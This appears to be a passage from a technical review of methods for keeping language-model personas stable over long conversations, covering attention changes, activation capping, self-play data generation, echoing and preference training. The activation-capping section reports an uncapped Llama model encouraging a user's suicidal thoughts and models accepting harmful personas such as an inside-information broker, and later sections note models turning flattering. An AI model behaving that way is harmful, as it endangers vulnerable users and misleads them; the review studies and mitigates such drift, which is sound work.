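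Robinette and colleagues also edited the earlier replies. The next reply was more likely to follow the rule when the earlier ones did, and compliance dropped sharply when they broke it. Two smaller models even followed rules that no message had stated. This is direct evidence that models imitate their own earlier replies, at least in matters of format, so developers have reason to correct lapses before they accumulate. For Gemma 2 27B, however, rewriting the faulty reply without restating the rule brought compliance at fifty rounds to only 40%.

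### Changing how the model attends to the persona

Li and colleagues proposed split-softmax, which forces a model to give more attention to its system prompt. If π is the share of attention that falls on the prompt, split-softmax raises it to π^k, where k lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller k means a stronger intervention. The new weight on token i is

α′_i = (π^k / π) × α_i for tokens in the system prompt
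α′_i = ((1 − π^k) / (1 − π)) × α_i for all other tokens

The weights still add up to one, and the proportions within each group stay the same. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%, and a share of 1% becomes 10%. The prompt's share still falls as the conversation grows, but by a factor of about three instead of ten. Leins and colleagues say the method guarantees the prompt a minimum share, but the formula doesn't set one.

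Split-softmax needs no training, but it changes every attention operation in the model for every token. A developer therefore needs the model's weights and modified code to run it, which rules out models available only through a provider's interface.

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three methods lowered scores on a general knowledge exam, so the researchers compared them at settings that lowered scores by the same amount. Split-softmax was at least as good as the others overall. At one such setting, it did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later, and guidance helped mainly in the first round. The test used LLaMA2-chat-70B, 16 turns and only five system prompts, one of which described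 a character. These results give little reason to prefer split-softmax to repetition for a long role-play, unless the repeated text takes up too much of the context window.

Robinette and colleagues kept the prompt's influence constant by changing how the model computes attention. Their method computes attention over the instruction and over the rest of the conversation separately, then mixes the two results in a ratio of 60 to 40, however long the conversation is. With Gemma 2 27B, compliance averaged 83% across the three lengths, against 78% for restating the rule and 46% with no remedy. With the older Gemma 7B, compliance fell from 57% to 41%, largely because the model began to give non-answers. A developer would have to test such a change on each new model, and even with Gemma 2 27B it gained only about five points over restating the rule.

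### Limiting internal activations

Activation capping, from Lu and colleagues, works on the Assistant Axis, the direction in a model's activations that separates its normal behaviour from its role-play. At a chosen layer it applies

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the activation, v the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ the model's position along it, and τ a minimum. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the model's position is 2, the formula adds 3v and moves the model back to 5. At a position of 7 it changes nothing. Capping therefore acts only when the model has strayed too far from the assistant.

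Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the positions they recorded while building the axis, which is close to the average for ordinary assistant behaviour. They applied it at every token in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Capping also requires access to the weights, because the developer must read and overwrite activations at each of these layers.

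Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. But that figure comes from prompts that directly assign a harmful persona, so it doesn't measure drift. The evidence on drift comes from a few long conversations that Lu and colleagues replayed with capping, using the same user messages. In one, the uncapped Llama had encouraged suicidal thoughts, while the capped model recognised the user's distress. These cases are encouraging for anyone protecting the default assistant, but they don't establish how often capping works.

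Capping can stop a model from behaving as an assigned persona would. Capped Qwen still accepted the role of a broker in inside information, but it refused the user's requests or redirected them to legal alternatives. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that the assistant's own traits stay active when a model plays a role, but not when it writes a character in a story. Capping might therefore suit a persona that is mostly the assistant with a name and a tone of voice, such as a patient customer adviser. It would probably make a Socratic tutor worse, because the default assistant tends to give the answer.

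Lu and colleagues mention that replacing the minimum in the formula with a maximum gives a cap from the other side, which could stop a character from sliding back towards the assistant. But keeping a model far from the assistant doesn't give it a particular character. Two of the three models they pushed a long way from the assistant began to write mystical, theatrical prose.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried a more specific direction in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 dialogues, once as the user and once as the assistant, and took the average difference between the activations. Then they steered the model towards the user role while it played a struggling maths student. Its similarity to real students rose from 2.61 to 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without steering, a prompt that described the individual student,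 gave the typical length of a message and told the model to reason first raised the score to 3.50.

Steering also worked against those descriptions. When the prompt described a student's writing style, the strongest steering lowered similarity from 3.49 to 3.20. It also exaggerated the role, with 57% of the steered student's messages expressing doubt, compared with 34% for real students. Jeong and colleagues steered by a fixed amount at every token, and a cap might overshoot less. But a general "user" direction can't distinguish one student from another, so a developer would probably need a separate direction for each persona or type of behaviour.

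### Whether training beats the best prompt

As of December 2026, no common benchmark compares trained models with the best available prompting for an assigned persona. Figures from separate studies can't substitute for one. Abdulhai and colleagues cut inconsistency by more than 55% with reinforcement learning, but that figure and the 87% that Leins and colleagues report measure different things on different models.

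The closest direct comparison of prompting and fine-tuning is *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), which had models predict what real students would say to a tutor. Small fine-tuned models generally did better than much larger prompted models. Even when the prompt contained leaked information about the student, including their exact errors, the prompted models did better only at reproducing those errors. Predicting a student's next message differs from staying in character for an hour, but the result suggests that examples can teach a manner of speaking that is hard to describe in a prompt.

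*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on role-play of up to 60 turns. Every model had access to a profile of about 2,000 tokens per character during training, but received only a 100-token summary in the test. Consistency fell by 5 points between 10 and 60 turns with the paper's own method, and by 22 with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. An untrained model given the full profile before every reply would have been a much stronger baseline. The best trained model performed only 86% as well with the summary as with the full profile, so training had replaced only part of the long prompt.

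Two other studies partly address whether training is needed. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reported results for fine-tuned models and memory systems side by side, but it examined what a model infers about its user. *THEATRON* (2026) tested personas in simulated stock trading and compared ways of prompting. Including an example or prompting the model to reason step by step changed its trades but didn't consistently make them steadier. After trying one clever prompt, a developer therefore can't assume that prompting has reached its limit or that a longer prompt will do better.

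A team can run the missing comparison on its own personas with three versions of the same base model: one that is given the full persona description before every reply, one that also receives corrections from a monitor, and one that is trained to keep the persona and given the same prompt as the first. If only the trained version gets a shorter prompt, the team can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt.

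### When to train

In some cases, a developer's access to the model determines whether training is possible. A developer using a closed model can add text to the context and pay for a monitor, but can train the model only if the provider offers fine-tuning. Developers can use every remedy if the model's weights are open.

Some current models may not need training. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played characters in simulated story worlds, and their trait scores ended within five points of where they started on a 100-point scale. A model without a persona fell thirteen points on the same measure. These scores come from interviews with the characters, though, and self-descriptions can stay steady while behaviour drifts. A developer should check for the same stability in open conversation before deciding against training.

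Training is easiest to justify when the persona conflicts with the model's default behaviour. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) reports a simulated elementary school pupil who solves problems with formal algebra. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, when setting up a phone for someone sceptical of social media, chose photo-sharing and public feed apps. Both models completed the task competently, so greater ability alone won't fix this. They have to suppress behaviour that earlier training rewarded, and repeating the persona may not be enough. A reminder at turn 8 also comes too late if a model playing a depressed patient sounds recovered by the third message.

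The number of personas affects the decision because a prompt works for a new character as soon as someone writes it. A company with one character and heavy traffic can train that character into the weights and shorten the prompt. A platform whose users write their own personas would have to train the general skill of following a persona, then test it on personas that were not in the training data. Behaviour-specific advice is also hard to extend to new personas, since most have no established scale for the monitor to use.

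The need for training depends partly on conversation length. In a ten-turn exchange, repeating the persona description before every reply adds little text and may be enough. Over hundreds of turns, the repeated text and the monitor's calls add up, and any remaining drift has more time to grow. Training removes some of this overhead, but only if its effect lasts in conversations longer than those in the training data.

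If training costs C, and the prompting remedy costs d more per conversation than running the trained model, training pays for itself after C/d conversations. With invented figures of $20,000 for training, including data and testing, and five cents saved per conversation, that is 400,000 conversations. For scale, Xu and colleagues used eight H100 processors to train a 7-billion-parameter model without updating all of its weights.

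The calculation should cover only the time until the team changes its base model. *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency* (2026) points out that fine-tuned roles transfer poorly to a new foundation model, whereas a developer can copy a prompt to the new model and test it the same day. If the team in the example expects to switch models after six months, it needs more than 2,000 conversations a day to recover its costs.

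## Generating long dialogues for training

Training a model to keep a persona requires example conversations in which a speaker keeps one for a long time. Recordings of people doing this are scarce, and recordings from therapy or customer support raise privacy problems. Many teams therefore use self-play, in which language models play both speakers and the dialogue becomes training data. Self-play is inexpensive and has no fixed limit on length, but the models writing the data also tend to drift from their personas, the same problem the training is meant to fix.

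### The steps of a self-play pipeline

The steps below follow the pipeline of Luo and Laban, with other teams' choices where they differ.

The first step is to create personas. Luo and Laban randomly choose an age between 18 and 65, one of 76 occupations, one of 50 cities, one of 44 conversation topics, an emotion and its intensity, and settings for traits such as assertiveness. *OpenCharacter* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from Persona Hub, a public collection of one-sentence descriptions, and uses GPT-4o to invent a name, appearance, life history and personality for each.

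Some randomly generated forms describe implausible people, such as an 18-year-old student who wants advice on a retirement pension. Luo and Laban have a model accept or reject each form, and they generate new ones until one is accepted. A model then turns the accepted form into a short description that begins "You are" and includes a goal for the conversation.

In *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*, Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023) built profiles from single sentences and used a smaller model to check whether any two sentences contradicted each other. This check misses conflicts that only appear when three or more sentences are combined. For example, any two of "I have two siblings", "My only brother is called Tom" and "I never had a sister" can be true together, but all three can't.

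The next step is to pair the speakers. Luo and Laban pair each persona, which they call the client, with a responder that talks to it as a peer. Jandaghi and colleagues pair personas that share several categories, such as work or food, because they expect common subjects to make conversations livelier. The speakers don't have to agree, since a vegetarian and a butcher can both talk about food.

Each speaker should then receive only its own instructions. Jandaghi and colleagues instead had one model write whole dialogues with both profiles in its prompt. A character written this way can react to facts its partner has never mentioned, which the trained model won't be able to do in use. Luo and Laban prove that two separately prompted speakers can produce any dialogue that one writer can, since the two prompts may be identical, but they add that this doesn't make the dialogues better.

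The speakers take turns until a stopping rule applies. In Luo and Laban's pipeline, another model reads the last few messages and ends the conversation once the client has signalled closure, for instance by thanking the other speaker, and has raised no new question or worry. The pipeline also limits conversations to 50 messages. A team that wants sixty-turn dialogues has to give the speakers enough to talk about, or the closure rule will end most of them early.

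Teams can check a dialogue for faults while generating it or afterward. Abdulhai and colleagues restated the models' roles to them at every step and regenerated a message when a speaker departed from its role. Teams can also score finished dialogues with the consistency measures described earlier and discard the worst.

Finally, the team decides which messages the model should learn to write. With r_t for a reply, p for the persona, h_{t−1} for the earlier conversation and u_t for the partner's latest message, the training loss is

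L = − Σ_{t∈S} log π(r_t | p, h_{t−1}, u_t)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the reply and S is the set of replies that count. Everything else stays in the context but adds nothing to the loss. Wang and colleagues excluded the system prompt and the user's instructions in this way. For a simulated patient, S should contain only the patient's replies. If the therapist's messages counted too, the model would learn to give therapy under a patient's persona.

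### An example with one rejected turn

Marek, an invented persona, is a 58-year-old bus driver whose wife died in the spring. His daughter talked him into counselling. He thinks talking changes nothing, and he answers personal questions with complaints about work. The prompt for the model playing the counsellor contains none of this, only an instruction to find out how he is sleeping.

The counsellor opens by asking Marek how his week has been. Marek answers, "They changed the 14 route again. Nobody asked the drivers." The counsellor says this sounds frustrating and asks whether it has kept him awake. For Marek's next message, the model proposes, "Sleep is so important. Have you tried writing down when you wake up?"

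The pipeline rejects this message because Marek has started to advise the counsellor. A check for factual contradictions might have accepted it, since nothing in his profile rules out an interest in sleep. The model's next attempt is "I'm up at four anyway. First bus is at five." This answers the question and shows Marek steering the conversation back to work. "Not too bad, thanks for asking" would also pass most filters, but a model trained on it would learn almost nothing about Marek.

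Marek's two accepted replies count towards the loss. The counsellor's messages remain as context, and the pipeline deletes the rejected message so that later replies can't build on it.

### Five collections compared

Dialogue can also come from fiction. *Beyond Dialogue* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to extract conversations from 123 novels and scripts, at about five cents each. The table compares this collection with the four already mentioned.

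| Collection | Size | Length | Source of the text | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jandaghi and colleagues | 5,000 personas, 20,000 dialogues | A whole chat in one output | One model writes both speakers | Removes unfaithful and toxic dialogues, then keeps the best candidate |
| Yu and colleagues | 311 characters, 3,552 dialogues | 6.5 turns on average | Novels and scripts | Removes incoherent dialogues and conflicts with the profile |
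| Wang and colleagues | 20,000 characters, 306,000 replies | Mostly one instruction and one reply | A model answers existing instructions in character | None described |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | About 800 dialogues for each of three tasks | 10, 20, 40 or 60 turns | Two prompted models | Regenerates messages when a speaker forgets its role |
| Luo and Laban | 4,500 personas, 45,000 dialogues | Up to 50 messages | Two prompted models | Rejects implausible personas |

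Only the last two collections contain long conversations. The others are still useful because they tested choices that also affect long dialogues.

Jandaghi and colleagues improved their generator by reusing its best dialogues as examples. The model wrote several candidate dialogues from five examples, and the researchers used a second set of prompts to pick the best one, which they added to the examples for the next round. Over three rounds, the share of Turing test comparisons that the synthetic dialogues lost to human-written ones fell from 17.2% to 8.8%.

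Wang and colleagues compared rewriting the answers in existing instruction datasets to be in character with writing new in-character answers. They trained Llama 3 8B on each and had GPT-4o score the results from 1 to 5 on a role-play test. With the same instructions and the same writing model, the model trained on rewritten answers scored 4.37 and the one trained on new answers scored 4.66. Llama 3 8B scored 4.62 before this training, so the rewritten answers lowered its score. They suspect that the original answers were poor.

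After training on twenty thousand characters, the final model scored 4.52 on the full version of the test, up from 4.45. The gain came mainly from speaking style and from avoiding toxic replies. The score for persona consistency went from 4.54 to 4.51, so the training did not make the model more consistent, even in single replies.

Yu and colleagues examined mismatches between character profiles and their dialogue. A profile of Hermione Granger may describe her as bookish, encouraging, verbose and bossy, but a given scene may show only the first two traits. In 800 scenes from an earlier Harry Potter dataset, about 70% of the dialogues departed from the character profile in some way. A model trained on such pairs learns to ignore parts of the profile.

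To fix this, they edited the profile for each dialogue, keeping only the traits that GPT-4o found in it. When they trained Mistral-Nemo with unedited profiles, its score for showing the right character traits fell from 74.1 to 71.6. With edited profiles, it was 74.4. Qwen2-7B also scored higher with edited profiles than with unedited ones, but for both models the differences are less than twice their standard error, so the evidence is weak.

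Editing the profile makes sense for novels, because their dialogue is fixed. In self-play, it could hide the fault that training should correct. If a simulated patient with depression sounds cured by the third message, deleting the depression from the profile makes the profile and dialogue consistent, but the model then gets no practice at continuing to portray a depressed patient. Regenerating the reply is better.

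### Giving each speaker its own view of the conversation

The main technical idea in Luo and Laban's pipeline concerns the labels on earlier messages. Chat models learn to write the assistant's messages from transcripts that label each message "user" or "assistant", so a single labelled transcript can't suit both models in a conversation. If it labels the client "user" and the responder "assistant", the model playing the client receives the responder's messages labelled as its own and is likely to continue in the responder's voice.

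Luo and Laban instead store each message with the speaker's real identity, as a pair (s_k, c_k) of speaker and content. Before model i writes, the pipeline replaces every speaker label with

φ_i(s_k) = SELF if s_k = i, and PARTNER otherwise

The words and their order stay the same. In the example above, the complaint about the 14 route is labeled SELF when the model writes for Marek and PARTNER when it writes for the counsellor.

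To test this, they generated conversations of up to 20 messages for 50 personas, three per persona, using either a standard labelled transcript or separate views. Separate views reduced drift, as reported earlier. The reductions were reliable for all three models on questions about values or coping with stress, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions about motivation (p = 0.46). The models ran with randomness turned off, so the three conversations for each persona may be nearly identical, and the p-values may overstate the certainty of the results.

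The effect on echoing, in which one speaker takes over the partner's role, was much larger. The next table gives the share of conversations in which human annotators found echoing under the standard transcript, based on a sample of 50 for each pairing.

| Model playing the client | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
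| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With separate views, the annotators found no echoing in any pairing. The paper's text says they read every conversation in this condition, but the caption of the results table says they checked only those an LLM judge had flagged. If the caption is right, the result leaves out any echoing the judge missed, and this judge is known to miss some.

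The judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations with separate views, and the annotators rejected all of these flags. Under the standard transcript, almost all of its flags had been correct. A judge that works well on faulty data can therefore become unreliable once the data improve, and a team using this judge as an automatic filter could discard up to a quarter of its sound dialogues.

### Echoing and swapped roles

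Correct labels don't always prevent echoing. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models bargained over hotel rooms, cars and supplies, one as the customer and one as the seller. Each had private goals and its own version of the conversation history. In one hotel booking, the customer began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

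Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% across more than 2,500 conversations, depending on the model and the setting. GPT-4o judged the conversations and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations regardless of the prompt, while GPT-5 echoed in 2% to 10%. Models playing customers echoed more often than those playing sellers, perhaps because training gives models more practice at representing a business than at being its customer.

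The results for open models matter most to trainers, who often generate data with them. Llama 3.1 8B echoed in 11.5% of the sales conversations and the 70B version in 9.1%. In doctor-patient consultations, most models didn't echo at all, but Llama 3.1 8B did in 30%. A team that uses this model to write patient dialogues should therefore check for patients who talk like doctors.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average and became more likely as the conversation went on. Each speaker had at most 12 turns, and conversations often ended in fewer than ten, so the study doesn't show how common echoing becomes after forty or sixty. Echoing rarely stopped the speakers from completing their transaction. About 93% of all the conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers counted echoing only among these. A filter that only checks whether the speakers reached their goal would therefore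 miss the echoing.

One speaker's lapse can lead both speakers to swap roles completely. In Luo and Laban's example of the client who recommends a budget, the client later tells the responder, "I'm here for you," and the responder thanks the client for the support. Each later message is a sensible reply to the one before, and the dialogue reads well to anyone who hasn't seen the personas.

Luo and Laban suggest three causes: confusing labels, post-training that rewards helpfulness, and a feedback loop in which each speaker treats the other's lapse as the new norm. Giving each speaker a separate view of the conversation addresses the labels and may weaken the loop, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the trained tendency to help remains. This could explain why Shekkizhar and colleagues still found so much echoing.

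Shekkizhar and colleagues tried several remedies. Prompting the customer not to care about the hotel's revenue helped only some models. Step-by-step reasoning before each reply lowered the average echoing rate only from 37.7% to 32.8%, and more reasoning made no difference. Restating the speaker's identity every few turns led to disordered conversations. The best remedy was to make the model fill in a short field naming its role before each message, which cut echoing to 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. A data pipeline can use this field during generation and delete it before training.

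### Attractor states

Long conversations between models can end up sounding alike, even if both speakers keep their roles. An attractor state is a stable set of behaviours that a model's conversations settle into, whatever the subject. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts a well-known case in which copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other and, in at least 90% of conversations, moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

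Ko and Geiping looked for milder versions of this in debates. In each debate, two models argued opposite sides of one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Some debates were between copies of the same model and others between different models. The abstract mentions seven models, but the method section lists ten, including small versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The researchers used an embedding model to turn each reply into a vector of 384 numbers, then subtracted the average vector for the topic. The remainder mostly reflected how a model argued.

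Debates between copies of the same model started out similar across models and then separated by model. The same happened when the speakers had no side to defend, and repeated runs ended similarly. Ko and Geiping also report a separation score, which divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own, and they treat values above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score is above 1 for any data, even when the groups overlap completely. The repeated runs and the neutral debates are better evidence of separation.

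When two different models debated, they usually moved towards each other. The measure of this is

C = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|

where m_A and m_B are the two models' final replies when they debate each other, and s_A and s_B are their final replies when each debates a copy of itself. C averaged 23.6% over 17 pairs. It ranged from −1.3% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash to 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano. Part of the average may have a simpler cause, because m_A and m_B come from the same conversation and s_A and s_B from different ones. Neighbouring replies tend to share words and examples even if neither speaker has changed its manner.

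The models also differed in how far they moved toward their partners. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it does when talking to a copy of itself and 1 means it ends where its partner does, GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.67 and Claude Haiku scored 0.27. Claude Haiku's partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku tends to do. Partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering.

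Assigned opinions often faded too. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models drifted towards neutral whether they had been assigned to support or oppose a proposal, and some GPT models assigned to oppose one came to support it. Grok 4.1 kept a strong position throughout. These models were given a position to argue but no personal history or character, so the results don't apply directly to personas. If personas fade in a similar way, many different characters in the training data could sound like the same model by turn 20.

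### How these faults reach the trained model

Fine-tuning makes a model imitate its data, including the faults. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples, so if a quarter of the replies late in the training dialogues break persona, a well-trained model will break persona about as often in similar contexts.

Three small models wrote the dialogues of Abdulhai and colleagues. On average across the models, the judge marked about 27% of the patients' lines, 31% of the students' and 18% of the conversation partners' as inconsistent with the persona. Even allowing for the judge's errors, fine-tuning on the whole collection would teach a model a good deal of drift. The same concern applies to Open Character Training, a method for shaping an assistant's character whose data includes conversations between copies of the model.

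Keeping only perfect dialogues removes most of the long ones. If each of a speaker's replies has a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others, a conversation with five such replies has a 59% chance of being free of faults, and one with thirty has only a 4% chance. Real faults cluster, so more long dialogues would remain than in this example, but the filter would still remove a larger share of long dialogues than short ones. Cutting each dialogue at its first fault would also leave mostly short dialogues, with an average of only nine replies under the same assumption.

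Checking each reply as the model writes it works much better. At the same 90% pass rate, the pipeline needs about 1.1 attempts per reply, and every conversation can reach its full length. Checking each reply also keeps faulty ones out of the history, where they would make later faults more likely. It requires a call to the judge for each attempt.

Any strict filter also favours generic replies, because they make few specific claims that could fail. If each specific claim independently has an 80% chance of passing the judge, a conversation with ten of them passes about 11% of the time, while one made up of pleasantries always passes. A model trained on the conversations that pass would score well on consistency but have little character.

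The definition of faithfulness in Jandaghi and colleagues allows this. A dialogue D is faithful to a profile if, for every statement π in the profile,

P(π | D) ≥ P(π)

Reading the dialogue must not make any statement in the speaker's profile less likely to be true. A chat about the weather meets this condition because it leaves every probability unchanged. To guard against this, Jandaghi and colleagues required that a reader could infer at least one statement about each speaker, and they preferred deeper conversations. A dialogue can still leave four of the five statements in a profile unused.

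A pipeline therefore needs a second filter that selects dialogues in which the persona shows. Yu and colleagues had a model rate how strongly each passage of a novel expressed its characters and dropped the low-scoring ones. For self-play, a team could list the traits in the profile and count how many appear in the early, middle and late parts of each dialogue.

Luo and Laban checked whether their personas were recognisable by comparing embeddings of the client's messages. When GPT-4o-mini played both parts, the most similar other conversation came from the same persona 96% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each persona includes a subject, such as debt or a family quarrel, and conversations can match on subject even if the character is missing. A fairer test would compare different personas discussing the same subject.

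### Choosing the partner

A persona is most visible when the conversation partner challenges it, so the partner's behaviour matters as much as how the dialogues are filtered. Abdulhai and colleagues came closest to building such challenges into their data. Their simulated students had a preferred way of learning, and the teacher's methods could differ from it. A student who prefers discussion would have a reason to object to a lecture. The researchers didn't compare this teacher with one who adapted to the student's preference, so the benefit for training is plausible but unproven.

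Telling a model to disagree may not be enough. The debaters in Ko and Geiping's study had explicit instructions to take opposite sides, and many softened anyway. A partner that starts out sceptical of Marek may be congratulating him on his progress by turn 15. Fixed challenges at set points avoid this problem because the pipeline inserts them even if the partner model has softened. The scripted friend described earlier almost stopped the decline in a simulated student's ADHD symptoms. But a script can make replies formulaic, so scripted challenges probably work best as occasional interruptions to free conversation.

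Using different models for the two speakers seems to reduce echoing. In the table of echoing rates above, five of the six mixed pairings had less echoing than the same client model paired with itself. With DeepSeek as the client, the rate fell from 41% to 12% when GPT-4o-mini replaced DeepSeek as the responder. The choice of client model mattered more, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest echoing rate as the client with every partner. These figures come from the standard transcript. With separate views, annotators reported no echoing, so there was no difference between pairings to measure.

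The partner also affects how varied the data are. Luo and Laban generated ten conversations for each persona and measured their average distance from their common centre. With GPT-4o-mini as the responder, this distance was 0.08 or 0.09 for every client model, while with DeepSeek it was between 0.18 and 0.34. Luo and Laban interpret tight clusters as a sign of a coherent persona, but they may also mean that the ten conversations are nearly the same, in which case training on all ten would add little to training on one.

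Even a good partner model will leave its habits in the data if it is the only one used. For example, if every simulated patient talks to the same flattering therapist, a model trained to play the patient may learn to flatter back and may get no practice with a blunt therapist. Rotating several partner models, some warm and some difficult, should reduce this risk. To test this, a team could generate two training sets of equal size from the same personas, one with a single agreeable partner and one with a varied group. The team would then train a copy of the same model on each set and test both copies with partners that appear in neither.

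## Fine-tuning on example dialogues and preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation both train the model on existing dialogues, without having it generate new conversations. Both are simpler than reinforcement learning, but only preference optimisation targets particular faults.

### Why imitation doesn't penalise contradictions

Let x be everything the model receives before it replies: the persona, the conversation so far and the latest message. If the example reply y consists of tokens y_1 to y_n, the supervised loss is

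L_SFT = −Σ_{i=1…n} log π(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1})

This is the loss from the previous section for a single reply, written out token by token. It falls as the model gives each token of the example a higher probability. The formula includes only the example reply, so it doesn't penalize a reply that contradicts the example any more than one that harmlessly paraphrases it.

Nora, the nurse in the earlier example, works nights. Suppose a training reply reads "I work nights", and two models both give "nights" a probability of 0.5 after "I work". One model gives most of the remaining probability to "late", and the other gives it to "days". Both have a loss of 0.69 on this word, although the second model will contradict Nora's profile almost half the time.

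Training makes "days" less likely because the probabilities must add up to one. But each step lowers a wrong word's score in proportion to the probability it already has, so the scores of "late" in the first model and "days" in the second fall by the same amount. The step also makes "I work" more likely, and "I work days" begins with the same words. With enough examples, faithful replies displace the contradictory ones, but the loss doesn't treat contradictions differently from other wrong answers.

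Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, added the missing term. For a reply y⁻ that contradicts the context, they used

L_UL = −Σ_i log(1 − π(y⁻_i | x, y⁻_1, …, y⁻_{i−1}))

which grows as the contradicting reply becomes more likely. The contradictions came from a dataset that labels whether one line of dialogue conflicts with another. The team applied the same penalty to copying, the fault that made Deborah repeat her partner's sentence about Duluth. In persona-based chats, the share of word sequences that the model copied from its context fell from 11.3% to 3.5%, and the model still predicted human replies about as well as before. The penalty for contradictions is blunt, however. It applies to every token of the bad reply, so "I work days" also makes "I work" less likely.

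### The preference loss

Most teams now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares two whole replies. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between replies, then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one training stage can replace both stages.

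Their derivation starts from the goal of the second stage, which is to maximise

E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R is the reward, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model before training, KL measures how far the trained model π has moved from that copy, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible model for this goal is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

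R(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is far too expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible reply. But a standard model of human choice says that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels. The loss therefore needs only the probabilities that the two models give to the two replies:

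L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

Each training step raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻. The step is largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

### Building a pair

Preference pairs can come from replies the pipeline has already accepted or rejected. In the earlier example of Marek, the bus driver, the pipeline rejected a reply in which he gave the counsellor advice about sleep and accepted "I'm up at four anyway. First bus is at five." For DPO, the team keeps both, using the accepted reply as y⁺, the rejected reply as y⁻, and the persona and conversation they share as x.

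Before training, π and π_ref are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose training makes the accepted reply twice as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.59. It would fall to the same value if the accepted reply became half as likely and the rejected one a sixteenth as likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' log-ratios. In that case, both replies lose probability to others that the team has never looked at. Adding a small supervised loss on y⁺ guards against this.

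The two replies should differ in little besides the fault. If the good replies come from a large model and the bad ones from a small model, they will also differ in length and vocabulary, and training will reinforce those differences too. Rafailov and colleagues sample both replies from the starting model. They recommend supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies first when the pairs come from elsewhere, so that the starting model is closer to the data.

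The choice of bad reply also determines which fault the model learns to avoid. Pairing Marek's reply with one in which he drives a taxi discourages contradictions, while pairing it with "Not too bad, thanks for asking" discourages generic replies, which a check for contradictions would not catch. A team worried about drift needs pairs from late in conversations as well as from early in them.

There is some evidence from ordinary post-training that preference pairs suppress traits more than imitation does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice, through the training of OLMo-3. The directions formed early in pretraining and survived post-training. Supervised fine-tuning had uneven effects on the traits, and most of the suppression happened during DPO. The stages were general-purpose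 and ran in a fixed order, so the result doesn't show whether the suppression came from DPO itself, its data, or its place in the sequence.

### Pairs that teach a model to read its persona

In *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues used DPO to make models follow whichever persona they are given. They first trained models to pick the profile sentence most relevant to a conversation and to write a reply. They then applied DPO, using the human reply from PersonaChat as y⁺ and the model's own reply to the same conversation when it wasn't given the persona as y⁻.

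A classifier scored each reply by comparing it with every sentence of the profile, adding 1 if the sentence implied the reply and subtracting 1 if they conflicted. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.909 after both stages and 0.641 without the second. It scored 0.442 when the second stage used only the human replies, without the bad replies paired with them.

However, the measure favours replies that recite the profile, since a reply that merely fits it scores 0. The team also used this score to decide when to stop training. Human ratings improved much less. On a scale from 1 to 3, persona consistency was 2.82, compared with 2.69 for the best alternative way of adapting the same model, and coherence was no better than in the untrained model.

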